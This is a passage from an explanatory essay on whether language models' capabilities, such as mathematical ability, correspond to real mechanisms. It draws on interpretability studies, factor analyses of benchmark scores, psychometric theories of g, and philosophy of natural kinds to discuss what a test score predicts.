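| Language | 20.4 points | Less than 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning tasks evidently share some important neurons. Average accuracy before the intervention was a little over 80%, so a drop of 32 points is large. But two tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of only 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If overlap means the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, two tasks with an overlap of 12.9% share only about 23% of their top neurons. Some tasks in the same domain were also close variants, such as arithmetic in different formats, which would raise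 the average.

Han's results for language also seem to conflict with AlKhamissi's. Removing AlKhamissi's language units left models unable to understand questions of any kind, while interfering with Han's language neurons barely affected reasoning. This is probably because AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the units that respond most strongly to sentences, while Han and colleagues changed the activity of neurons that distinguish between answers to specific questions about language, such as whether a verb should be singular. Both groups found language-specific parts, but probably not the same ones.

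Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the amount of sharing between circuits for different tasks depends heavily on the size of the parts examined. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP layers, the circuits looked much alike. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits.

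For circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points, so they were much more specific. But they varied between examples of the same task. The neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Large parts therefore seem to serve almost every task, while small parts serve only some examples of a task.

Addition was a partial exception. Removing the heads and MLP layers found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks. This is good evidence that addition has some machinery of its own, although it could contain many separate rules.

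The results also depend heavily on the method. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between tasks at the level of neurons, even for addition and logic, except between two closely related sets of science questions. Han and colleagues put addition and logic in the same domain, but their models were much larger, and they selected neurons by importance to the task as a whole rather than by how often they recurred across examples. It isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

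A part shared between tasks may not do the same job in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that an attention head used in two tasks might respond to different facts or affect later parts differently. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), many heads took part in several steps of a deduction, such as reading a rule and reading a fact. Llama 3.1 8B shared heads mainly between reading steps, while Qwen models shared them between decisions.

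Conversely, different parts of a model can be organised in the same way. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), attention heads and neurons divided the work similarly across six instruction-following tasks, but the most important heads and neurons for each task overlapped little. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) found more sharing in a simpler behaviour, reusing material from the prompt. Searches on different kinds of relation found different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly contained a common component that worked across the relations.

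None of these studies found a mechanism that explains most of a model's overall reasoning ability. The best evidence is for a modest set of neurons that matter to many formal reasoning tasks. Han and colleagues showed that interfering with such neurons impairs reasoning, but they didn't show how much reasoning a model could do with those neurons and little else.

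## Why would scores on different tests rise together?

Language models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others, even though nobody has found a single mechanism behind most of what a model can do. A model that is good at school mathematics is usually good at law questions and programming too. The simplest explanation would be one underlying ability that affects every score.

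Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests tend to rise together. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, caused this. Critics have since shown that different causes can produce the same scores, and their arguments also apply to language models.

### How strong is the pattern?

If two tests have a correlation of 1, their scores rise together exactly, and if the correlation is 0, one score doesn't help predict the other. To summarize the correlations among many tests, researchers use factor analysis or a similar method, principal component analysis. Both methods give each model a few numbers, called factors or components, that researchers can use to approximately reconstruct all its scores. The more variance a factor explains, the more of the differences between models they can reconstruct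 from that factor alone.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than in people, for whom the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance. Part of the difference may come from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, which makes scores more reliable, and none covered spatial ability. A single factor fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac got an acceptable fit only after adding a second factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of tests.

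Burnell, Hao and colleagues seem to disagree in an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together, these explained 82% of the variance. But the average correlation between tasks was 0.56, which implies that a single component would explain at least 58% of the variance. Their method divides this shared variance among three factors that correlate with one another, so the disagreement is partly about how to describe similar data.

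Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models from 21 families, none of them trained to follow instructions. The first principal component of the models' scores on eight benchmarks explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute.

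More recent analyses have found similar results. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single index of capability. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported that one component explained about half the variance in the underlying scores. A second component had borderline statistical significance. Models with high values on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

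These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, which raises every correlation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to correct for this by subtracting the average improvement over time. Among 19 models tested on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance before the correction and 77% after it, so newer models being better doesn't fully explain the pattern.

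Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialized. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models released in the year up to March 2024 but 64% among those released after September 2024. However, the first group had eight models and the second only four, far too few to establish a trend.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities, because the correlations that remained after removing it averaged −0.24. But when five tests have nearly equal weights in a component, removing it makes the remainders of each model's scores add up to almost zero. If those remainders vary by the same amount on every test, their correlations must average about −0.25, whether or not the models' abilities trade off.

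### One order, one number

Under the quantization model, scores on different tests could rise together even without a general ability. If networks learn quanta in the same order, as Michaud and colleagues suppose, how many a network has learned determines its score on every test as well as its overall loss.

Suppose there are four tests of ten questions each. Every question depends on one quantum, and no two questions depend on the same one, so the tests have nothing in common. Six of the grammar quanta are among the first 1,000 in the Q Sequence, two more are among the first 10,000, and the last two are among the first 100,000. The quanta for the other tests tend to come later. Three models would then get these scores:

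| Quanta learned | Grammar | Arithmetic | Geography | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Every pair of tests has a correlation of at least 0.93, and a single component explains about 98% of the variance. If a fourth model scored 5 in arithmetic, we could infer that it had learned roughly 10,000 quanta and guess its other scores. Epoch AI uses its index in much the same way, calculating a model's expected score on every benchmark from one number.

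Louis Guttman described data of this kind in the 1940s. Results form a Guttman scale, or cumulative scale, if for any two people, one does at least as well as the other on everything. For example, pupils who can do long division can usually multiply, and those who can multiply can usually add. If there were no exceptions, we could work out which of these skills a pupil had from how many they had. Under the second conjecture, the string of ones and zeros that describes a network has all its ones first, so it is a row of a Guttman scale.

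Perfect Guttman scales are rare. Researchers measure how close a set of results comes to one by counting the results that the totals predict wrongly. In the example, three models answer 40 questions each, so two wrong predictions would leave 118 of 120 results correctly predicted, or 98%. Real models would fit the scale less well, because they learn in similar but not identical orders, as Liu, Sun and colleagues found. Often one model scores higher on one benchmark while another model scores higher on a different one, which can't happen on a perfect scale.

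In this account, the general factor describes how models differ and need not correspond to a component inside any of them. The largest model in the table has learned more separate things than the others, but it has no component that helps with both grammar and chemistry. If all three models had learned 10,000 quanta, their scores would be identical and there would be no variance for a general factor to explain, even though each model could do everything the middle one can do now.

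The scores still have a common cause in the training. In the quantization model, the number of quanta learned grows as a power of the network's size and of the amount of data. If the quanta for each test are spread fairly evenly along the Q Sequence on a logarithmic scale, all the scores will rise with the logarithm of training computation. The first component that Ruan and colleagues found behaves this way.

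### Overlapping samples

Spearman's argument for *g* used more than the fact that scores rise together. If a single factor causes all the correlations, the correlation between two tests is the strength of the first test's dependence on the factor multiplied by that of the second. For any four tests, it follows that

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄

where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on. Spearman took this pattern as the mark of a general factor.

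Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced a very close imitation of the pattern with dice. Each of ten imaginary tests had a score equal to the total of certain dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 counted towards between two and five, so there was no general factor. Thomson and some students threw all the dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys. Spearman's criterion, which should be about 1 if there is a general factor, came to 1.04. The experiment showed that the pattern doesn't require a general factor. But Thomson had carefully chosen which tests shared which dice, so it didn't show that the pattern would arise without such planning.

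Thomson's later version replaced the planned overlaps with random ones. Suppose the mind contains a large number of independent elements, N, each of which varies equally from person to person. Test i uses a random fraction p_i of them, and a person's score is the sum of the elements used. Two tests then share about p_i × p_j × N elements. Dividing this by the geometric mean of the numbers they use, p_i × N and p_j × N, gives the expected correlation:

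r_ij = √(p_i × p_j)

For example, if there are 1,000 elements and two tests use 250 and 360 of them, they will share about 90. The geometric mean of 250 and 360 is 300, so the correlation is 0.30. With four tests that use fractions of 0.25, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.64, the formula gives

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.30 × 0.56 = 0.168

r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.35 × 0.48 = 0.168

The six correlations fit Spearman's pattern exactly. A general factor would produce the same correlations if the four tests depended on it with strengths of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so nobody could tell from the correlations alone which of the two explanations is right.

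Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's theory is really a version of Spearman's, because if any element might help with any test, the whole collection amounts to a general ability divided into pieces. Tredoux also objects that the theory doesn't explain how the elements would coordinate on a problem that needs several steps in order. The first objection is partly right, since the sum of all the elements does behave like a general factor. But the difference between a sum of independent pieces and a single mechanism matters a great deal to someone who hopes to find *g* in a brain or a network.

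For language models, the size of the correlations is a bigger problem. If every test uses the same fraction of the elements, the correlation between tests equals that fraction. Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 would therefore require each test to use about 73% of what a model has learned. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A test of medical knowledge and a test of algebra seem unlikely to each use most of a model's knowledge. Han and colleagues also found little overlap between the neurons most important to tasks in different domains, though they compared only the top 0.1%.

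In Thomson's model, whether a person has one element is independent of whether they have another, so scores correlate only to the extent that tests use the same elements. But when networks learn quanta in the same order, a network that has a rare quantum also has all the more common ones, so scores can correlate strongly even between tests that share no quanta.

### Skills that help one another develop

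van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, compare minds with lakes. A lake with clean water might also have many fish and a wide variety of plants, and a statistical analysis of many lakes might turn up a general factor of lake quality. Ecologists wouldn't have to look for a single cause, because the parts of a lake affect one another. Van der Maas and colleagues propose that mental abilities similarly help one another grow. For instance, a better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies for solving problems, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. They call this mutualism.

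If x_i is a person's level of skill i, it grows at the rate

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + (a_i x_i/K_i) × (sum of M_ij x_j over the other skills)

Here a_i determines how quickly the skill develops, K_i is the level it would reach without help, and M_ij is how much skill j helps skill i. The first term describes growth that slows as the skill approaches its limit. The second adds the help from other skills. Growth stops when

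x_i = K_i + (sum of M_ij x_j over the other skills)

Suppose a person has two skills that help each other with strength M = 0.5, and each has a limit of K = 10 without that help. Both skills will end up at 20. If another person has a K of 13 for the first skill, the two skills will end up at 24 and 22, so the advantage in one spreads to the other. Even if the two limits are unrelated across a population, the final skills will have a correlation of 0.8, provided both limits vary by the same amount. The correlation arises as people develop, without a general ability to cause it. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) describes *g* in this case as only an index, which summarizes the skills but doesn't affect them.

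Something like this can happen in neural networks. In one of the parity experiments, networks learned a composite problem only if their training also included its parts. But there, simple skills mostly helped a harder one, whereas mutualism requires help in both directions, or at least in a circle. Skills in a small network also compete for capacity. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that scores in their model can still rise together despite a good deal of competition, but nobody knows the balance between help and competition in a large language model.

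### What would tell the explanations apart?

Epoch AI describes another possibility, which it calls the "contingent" world. In that world, customers want models that are good at many things, so developers work on each of them separately, and all the scores rise. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in either case, so researchers have to change something and see which scores move to tell the explanations apart.

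| Explanation | Source of the general factor | Effect of extra training on one skill |
|---|---|---|
| Shared learning order | Some models are further along the same list | Other scores stay about the same, or fall if room is short |
| Overlapping samples | Tests use some of the same elements | Other scores rise in proportion to the overlap |
| Mutualism | Skills help one another develop | Gains spread to other skills as training continues |
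| Separate efforts | Developers improve many skills at once | Other scores stay about the same |
| One shared ability | One mechanism is stronger in some models | All scores rise, if the training strengthens that mechanism |

Specialized training should disrupt a common ranking of models across tests. Burnell and colleagues compared their factors with whether each model had received instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and answer questions. Instruction tuning had a correlation of 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. A single number for each model's overall ability can't account for a difference that accompanies higher scores on one group of tests and lower scores on another. However, only eight of the 29 models had received this training, and they came from three companies and may have differed in other ways. Instruction tuning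 also moves a model away from predicting ordinary text, so lower language-modelling scores are unsurprising.

Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI also notes that highly specialized models may score poorly on its index even if they are very capable in their own field.

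Such exceptions are evidence against a single order for all models, but less clearly against the quantization model. How often a mechanism is used depends on the training data, so a network trained mainly on computer code should have a different Q Sequence from one trained on novels. Ruan and colleagues included some models trained specially on code, and the second and third components they found mainly reflected mathematics and programming. If most developers train on similar collections of text, we would expect one large component from the common order and a few small ones from differences in data. The studies found roughly this pattern, but it is also consistent with the other explanations.

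Researchers could learn more from a controlled experiment than from comparing finished products. They could train copies of the same model on different skills and measure how far each gain spreads. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't prepared for and checking whether scores on it still follow the general dimension. A strong correlation would be evidence against separate efforts as the explanation, but it would be consistent with either a shared ability or a shared order. Researchers also can't easily tell what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret.

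Interventions inside a network could test for a shared ability more directly. If one mechanism causes the general factor, weakening or strengthening it should change every score, with the largest changes in the scores most closely tied to the factor. Showing that damage to a mechanism lowers scores isn't enough to show that it causes the factor. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the units that respond most to language, models could no longer make sense of questions. But if weak and strong models both have such units, the units can't explain why some models score higher than others. A mechanism that explains the general factor has to differ between models, and giving a weak model the strong model's version should raise its scores on every test.

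Han and colleagues' results are some evidence against such a mechanism, since interfering with the neurons for one domain did little harm in the others. But their method of selecting neurons could have missed a mechanism that works the same way on every problem.

Researchers could also train many networks of the same size on the same data with different random seeds. If the general factor comes only from how far networks have progressed along a shared list of quanta, scores on different tests should be almost uncorrelated among networks that have learned equally many quanta. If it comes from a mechanism that forms better in some networks than in others, the networks where it forms better should score higher on every test.

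## Is a capability without a main mechanism a real property?

People cite mathematical ability, reasoning ability and other capability constructs to explain what models do. If no single mechanism produces most of the behaviour in question, a sceptic might conclude that such a construct doesn't refer to anything. The argument has two premises:

1. A capability construct is vindicated only if one mechanism explains most of the behaviour that people attribute to it.
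2. If the quantization model is right, no single mechanism explains most of the behaviour that people attribute to a broad capability.

If the quantization model is right, constructs for broad capabilities aren't vindicated. Vindicating a construct means showing that it refers to a real property of the AI model and isn't just a convenient label.

The premise about the quantization model is plausible but unproven. In the fits to measured loss curves, the most used quantum accounted for less than half of all uses in text prediction. But the same mathematics allows one common quantum to dominate a narrower capability, so the premise needs checking for each capability. The premise about vindication is more general, and philosophers disputed claims like it long before language models existed.

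### Splitting one category into several

The sceptic's best precedent comes from the study of memory. To control a patient's seizures, surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. The patient, known as H.M., could still learn new skills afterwards but could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) describes how neuroscientists used this case and later evidence to divide memory into kinds, including declarative memory for facts and events and procedural memory for skills.

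Their reasoning relies on a principle about natural kinds, which are categories that reflect real divisions in the world. Gold is a natural kind, while "things in my kitchen" is not. According to the principle, each instance of a natural kind has exactly one realizer, meaning one thing that makes it up or produces it. If researchers find two independent realizers where they expected one, they should split the kind in two.

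Li and Subramani found similar evidence in networks, where removing certain parts damaged addition far more than other tasks. If arithmetic skill consists of thousands of independent quanta, the principle would split it into thousands of kinds.

Craver accepts the conclusion about memory but thinks the principle has limits. A person's two kidneys work independently, yet we don't say there are two kinds of blood filtering, because both kidneys do the same thing. A frog contains countless mechanisms, but we don't split frogs into many kinds of thing for that reason.

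Craver uses the comparison with frogs to answer the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, who argued that the self is an illusion because no single thing in the brain corresponds to it. Part of his evidence was an optical illusion in which a disc looks larger when small circles surround it. People who reach for a poker chip surrounded by such circles still open their fingers to the correct width, so the system that guides the hand must be separate from the one that produces the conscious impression. Craver replies that the self may be an entity, like a frog, and that entities can contain many independent mechanisms. This reply doesn't show that mathematical ability is a real property, because mathematical ability is something a model does rather than an object with parts.

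Even so, the splitting principle is weaker than the sceptic's premise. For Craver, a mechanism is a set of parts organized so that together they produce some behaviour. A thousand quanta that worked together on each problem could therefore form one realizer, even if no single quantum explained most of the behaviour. The principle counts only against a capability whose quanta work independently.

Splitting memory also gave researchers categories broad enough to be useful. Someone who knows that a patient has lost declarative memory can predict many specific difficulties. If arithmetic skill were split into thousands of quanta, most of them would predict very little.

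Craver later raised a deeper problem for using mechanisms to settle which kinds are real. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) argues that convention partly determines which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. A blog post, *In Response to Craver* (2016), explains that a very abstract description lumps different mechanisms together, while a very detailed one makes each mechanism its own kind, and that the right amount of detail depends on what researchers want to do.

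The same difficulty arises in language models, where researchers can describe character counting as ten features or as one curve. Whether one mechanism explains most of a capability depends partly on which description they choose, so the number of mechanisms isn't a plain fact that the sceptic can use to decide whether the capability is real.

### Jade and the limits of generalization

*Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) offers the sceptic an argument about evidence. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Suppose people had seen millions of pieces of green jade, concluded that all jade is green, and then discovered that every piece was jadeite. They would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about the colour of nephrite.

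Kim blames the practice of treating unlike things as one category. If we allowed it freely, claims would be far too easy to support. A model that solves many algebra problems also fits the generalization "this model solves problems in algebra or topology". If its successes in algebra supported that generalization, they would also support the claim that it solves problems in topology, which it may never have attempted. Kim adds that dividing a category is harmless when the parts are alike. African emeralds are good evidence about other emeralds because all emeralds have the same structure.

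Kim then applies the argument to pain. If pain has one physical basis in humans and a completely different one in Martians, evidence that pain causes anxiety in humans gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians. Psychology would break up into separate theories for creatures with different structures.

Most of Kim's examples involve different creatures, but he also allows that a single system might produce the same state through several mechanisms. A network with thousands of mathematical quanta could be such a system. Its success in algebra might then be as little evidence of how it will do in geometry as the properties of jadeite are of the properties of nephrite.

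The jade example also depends on how people collected their samples. If a dealer stocks both minerals, and we choose 300 pieces at random and all 300 are green, we can be 95% confident that at least about 99% of the stock is green. The random choice justifies this inference even if the minerals are very different. But the inference covers only that dealer's stock, and another dealer might sell mostly nephrite. We can therefore still generalize about a property with different realizers, but less broadly.

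### Money and other things with many realizers

Some successful generalizations cover things that are physically very different. *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) gives the example of Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same official value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. People can pay with strings of shell beads, banknotes or a signed cheque. Any physical description that covered all these exchanges would be a long, disorderly list, but economists don't need the list to state or test the law.

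Money wouldn't be a real category by the sceptic's standard, and neither would most of what economists study. Fodor thought psychological categories would probably fail that standard too, because a nervous system may achieve the same result in many different ways.

Kim's jade argument was partly a reply to Fodor. Kim argued that if pain occurs exactly when one of its physical bases does, and those bases are too mixed to appear together in a scientific law, then pain shouldn't be able to appear in a law either. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock rejects Kim's conclusion that having many physical bases disqualifies psychological kinds from science. Fodor also replied to Kim, and Loewer (2009) took the title *Why is there anything except physics?* from a question in that reply.

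The disagreement is about why different realizers would behave alike. For money, there is a good answer. People accept whatever they expect others to accept, so shells and banknotes come to play the same role.

Training may have a similar effect on a network. It strengthens whatever lowers the loss, so the quanta for algebra and the quanta for geometry should both make correct answers more likely, however differently they work. This would justify some generalizations about how often the model succeeds, but not about how it reaches its answers or what kinds of mistakes it makes, since training does less to make those alike.

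Fodor's defence also applies only to categories that appear in real generalizations. Benchmark scores show some regularities. For example, they tend to rise with training computation within a family of models. These regularities make the scores scientifically useful, but a law about mathematical ability in particular would give stronger support for treating that ability as a real property.

### Clusters and patterns

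The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account of natural kinds, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. A member of the kind can lack some of these properties, so the account fits biological species, whose members vary, better than chemical elements.

Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011) discuss a case more like ours in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* They argue that psychiatric disorders have many causes and fuzzy boundaries, so no single essence gives rise to all their features. But they object to treating disorders as purely cultural categories, because that neglects the physiological mechanisms patients share. On their view, a category without a main cause can still be more than a convention.

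Mathematical ability could be a cluster of this sort, because models that are good at fractions are usually good at equations and word problems too. Boyd's account still requires something to hold the cluster together. Under the quantization model, the training process could do this, since most developers use similar text and networks learn quanta in similar orders. Such a cluster would be real but fragile, because a developer could break it up by training a model only on fractions.

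Daniel Dennett set a lower standard in the 1991 essay "Real Patterns". Roughly, a pattern in data is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if we also have to list exceptions.

For example, suppose that 1,000 models each answer 1,000 questions and get about half of them right. A complete record of the results takes a million bits, one for each answer. Suppose also that one number for each model's ability and one for each question's difficulty are enough to predict 90% of the results. Storing those 2,000 numbers takes about 20,000 bits, and recording which predictions are wrong takes about 470,000 more. This description is about half as long as the complete record, so by Dennett's standard, ability is a real pattern in these results.

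The saving would be the same whether each model's ability came from one mechanism or from ten thousand. Dennett's standard therefore lets us count capability constructs as real, despite the sceptic's objection, but a construct can meet it without providing any information about causes.

### Why mathematical ability isn't quite like temperature

Temperature is an even clearer counterexample to the sceptic's premise. The temperature of a simple gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy (energy of motion) of its molecules. Each molecule contributes only a minute share of that average, yet temperature is a real property, and physicists use it to predict which way heat will flow.

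Craver makes a similar point about the mass of a pile of sand, which is the sum of the masses of the grains. If the pile contained ten sizes of grain, we wouldn't conclude that it had ten kinds of mass. Properties that come from adding up or averaging many parts don't need a main part.

But mathematical ability lacks much of what makes temperature so useful. Molecules constantly collide and exchange energy, so every part of an undisturbed gas soon has nearly the same average energy. The average energy of a million randomly chosen molecules would typically be within 0.1% of the average for the whole gas. Nothing evens out a model's skills in this way, so a model that is excellent at algebra can remain poor at probability however long it runs.

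Molecules are also interchangeable, unlike quanta. Replacing one molecule with another of the same energy leaves the temperature unchanged, but replacing a network's mechanism for carrying a one with its memory of an obscure theorem would ruin its long addition. Quanta differ in what they do and how often the network uses them, and many are useful only in combination with others, so their contributions don't simply add up.

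As a result, we can infer less from two models' equal test scores than from two gases' equal temperatures. The gases will exchange no net heat when they touch, whatever they are made of, but models with the same score on a mathematics test may fail on completely different problems.

### A score as an index

A price index is a better comparison. To measure inflation, statisticians choose a basket of goods and average the changes in their prices, giving more weight to goods that households spend more on. The index can rise by 3% when rents rise by 6% and the price of televisions falls. It summarizes price changes but doesn't cause them.

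Psychologists make the same distinction between a score that reflects a hidden cause and a score that is only an index. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* explains that if test scores reflect a hidden cause, any good set of tests will measure the same thing, just as mercury and digital thermometers both measure temperature. Adding more tests will then make the measurement more precise. If a score is only an index, its parts define it, so replacing some of them changes what it measures, as replacing food prices with rents would in a price index.

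So there is no uniquely correct way to weight the parts. The paper argues that the choice is practical and depends mainly on what the index predicts well. It suggests that the number of books a person owns could belong in an index of intelligence, if people's surroundings help their abilities develop. It also points out that looking for the gene or brain area responsible for an index would be fruitless, just as there is no specific gene for health and no one place in the body where it is located.

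The parts of an index can still have definite causes. The paper gives the example of working memory, which may depend on identifiable brain processes even if general intelligence does not. Similarly, a model might have one mechanism for long addition and none for mathematics as a whole.

Some recent AI evaluations treat overall capability as an index. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates each system's level on eight dimensions and summarizes those levels with an average on a logarithmic scale. It also compares assumptions about how the dimensions combine. At one extreme, strength in one dimension makes up for weakness in another, and towards the other, the weakest dimension matters most.

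These assumptions affect what an average can predict. A system that scores 9 and 1 on two dimensions has the same simple average as one that scores 5 and 5, but the first system would do much worse on a task limited by the weaker dimension. An index of mathematical ability has the same weakness if solving a problem requires using several skills in sequence.

### Reliable success without a single mechanism

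Another way to defend capabilities as real properties is to define them by what a model would do. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". They don't assume that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to add, for instance, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding.

One proposed test uses only the model's behaviour. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If we change 23 to 24, the answer should change. If we instead ask for "the sum of 23 and 34", the answer should stay the same. A model that had been told to answer 57 to everything would fail the test, so its correct answer wouldn't count as evidence that it can add. An evaluator discards outputs that fail and checks how reliably the model succeeds on the rest.

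Harding and Sharadin's definition requires a model to succeed under some set of background conditions, such as a suitably worded prompt. A model can therefore have a capability that a badly worded test misses, just as someone who can recognize forged vases may fail to in poor light.

The definition requires that success continue when the circumstances change, not that it come from a single mechanism. Harding and Sharadin allow that a person who recognized forged vases by a shortcut would have the ability if the shortcut worked on every vase.

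A few mechanisms can explain most of a model's success on a test even when the model lacks the ability being tested. BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, largely explained its success. When researchers wrote examples in which these rules gave wrong answers, the model did much worse. This is a serious problem for the idea that a main mechanism is what makes a capability real, because the main mechanism may be the wrong one.

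Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the definition has limits. Behavioural tests can't distinguish two capabilities that would always produce the same outputs, and evaluators may sometimes need to look inside the model to find out what it is trying to do. They also leave evaluators to decide how much reliability is enough.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets an explicit standard of reliability, a minimum probability of success on each task, to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. An average score can hide this difference. A model that always solves 80% of the problems on a test and never solves the others would average 80%, and so would a model with an 80% chance of solving each problem. If the minimum were 90%, the first model would have the capability for four-fifths of the problems and the second for none. But with three independent attempts at every problem, the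 second would solve about 99% of them at least once, while the first would still solve 80%.

### What does 80% on a mathematics test tell us?

The practical differences between these positions are easiest to see in one example. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 mathematics problems and gets 800 right, as follows:

| Topic | Problems | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 600 | 540 | 90% |
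| Geometry | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| Probability | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

If we choose new problems at random from the same source, all the positions support about the same prediction. The model should get roughly 80% of them right, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points from the size of the test. As with the dealer's jade, the random choice justifies the prediction, so the number of mechanisms the model uses doesn't matter.

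This prediction assumes that the model hadn't memorized the test. Harding and Sharadin cite a study showing that GPT-4 had memorized much of a public collection of questions about cause and effect. Its score on those questions was therefore poor evidence of how it would do on new ones.

The prediction also fails if the mix of problems changes. For a user whose problems were 60% probability, 30% geometry and 10% algebra, the expected accuracy would be about 53%, even if the model did as well on each topic as before. Harding and Sharadin use the term "ecological validity" for the similarity between a test and the conditions in which people will use the model. An evaluator who treats the score as an index can adjust the weights to suit each user. This requires the results for each topic as well as the overall figure of 80%, so developers should publish them.

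A model's accuracy is harder to predict on rare types of problem. Suppose only five of the 1,000 problems involve a particular technique and the model solves four of them. On their own, those results are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 28% to 99%. The other 995 answers would help narrow that range if one hidden cause determined all the scores. But they might help very little if each technique depended on its own quanta, and we would then need to test more problems that use this technique.

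Under the quantization model, a technique that is rare in the training text as well as in the test probably needs quanta that are far down the Q Sequence. Accuracy on problems that require the technique is therefore more likely to be below the average for similar problems than above it.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* describes a sensible way to investigate such weaknesses, which is to look for groups of similar test items on which the model is consistently weak. A single wrong answer may only mean that the question was ambiguous or that the scoring program misread the answer. Developers can use the weak groups to decide what training data to add.

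Now suppose a developer trains the model only on probability and raises its accuracy on that topic from 35% to 85%. The model now solves 50 more problems, so its total score rises from 80% to 85% even if its algebra and geometry haven't improved. Someone who thought the score measured a single mathematical ability might conclude that this ability had grown and expect better geometry. We would have to look at the geometry results separately to see whether geometry had improved.

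The positions differ on these harder questions:

| View of mathematical ability | Accuracy on a rare type of problem | Effect of training on probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden cause | Can be estimated from the overall score and the difficulty of the problems | Other topics improve if the training strengthens the cause |
| Separate kinds for separate mechanisms | Needs separate evidence if the mechanisms differ | Other topics improve only if they share mechanisms with probability |
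| A real pattern with many realizers | Can be estimated if the pattern has held for similar problems | The pattern alone doesn't support a prediction |
| An index | Needs separate evidence | The total rises, whether or not other topics improve |
| Reliable success when the model tries | The evaluator should test it if it matters in use | The evaluator should test the trained model again |

The last row reflects Harding and Sharadin's view that further training produces a new model. We can use their definition to find out what the new model can do, but not to predict the result.

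### Prediction and causation

People expect a capability construct both to predict how a model will perform and to identify a cause of its performance, but the example suggests separating the two. Even if mathematical ability has no main mechanism, a score of 80% can predict performance well on problems like those on the test, so the sceptic's argument doesn't count against using it that way.

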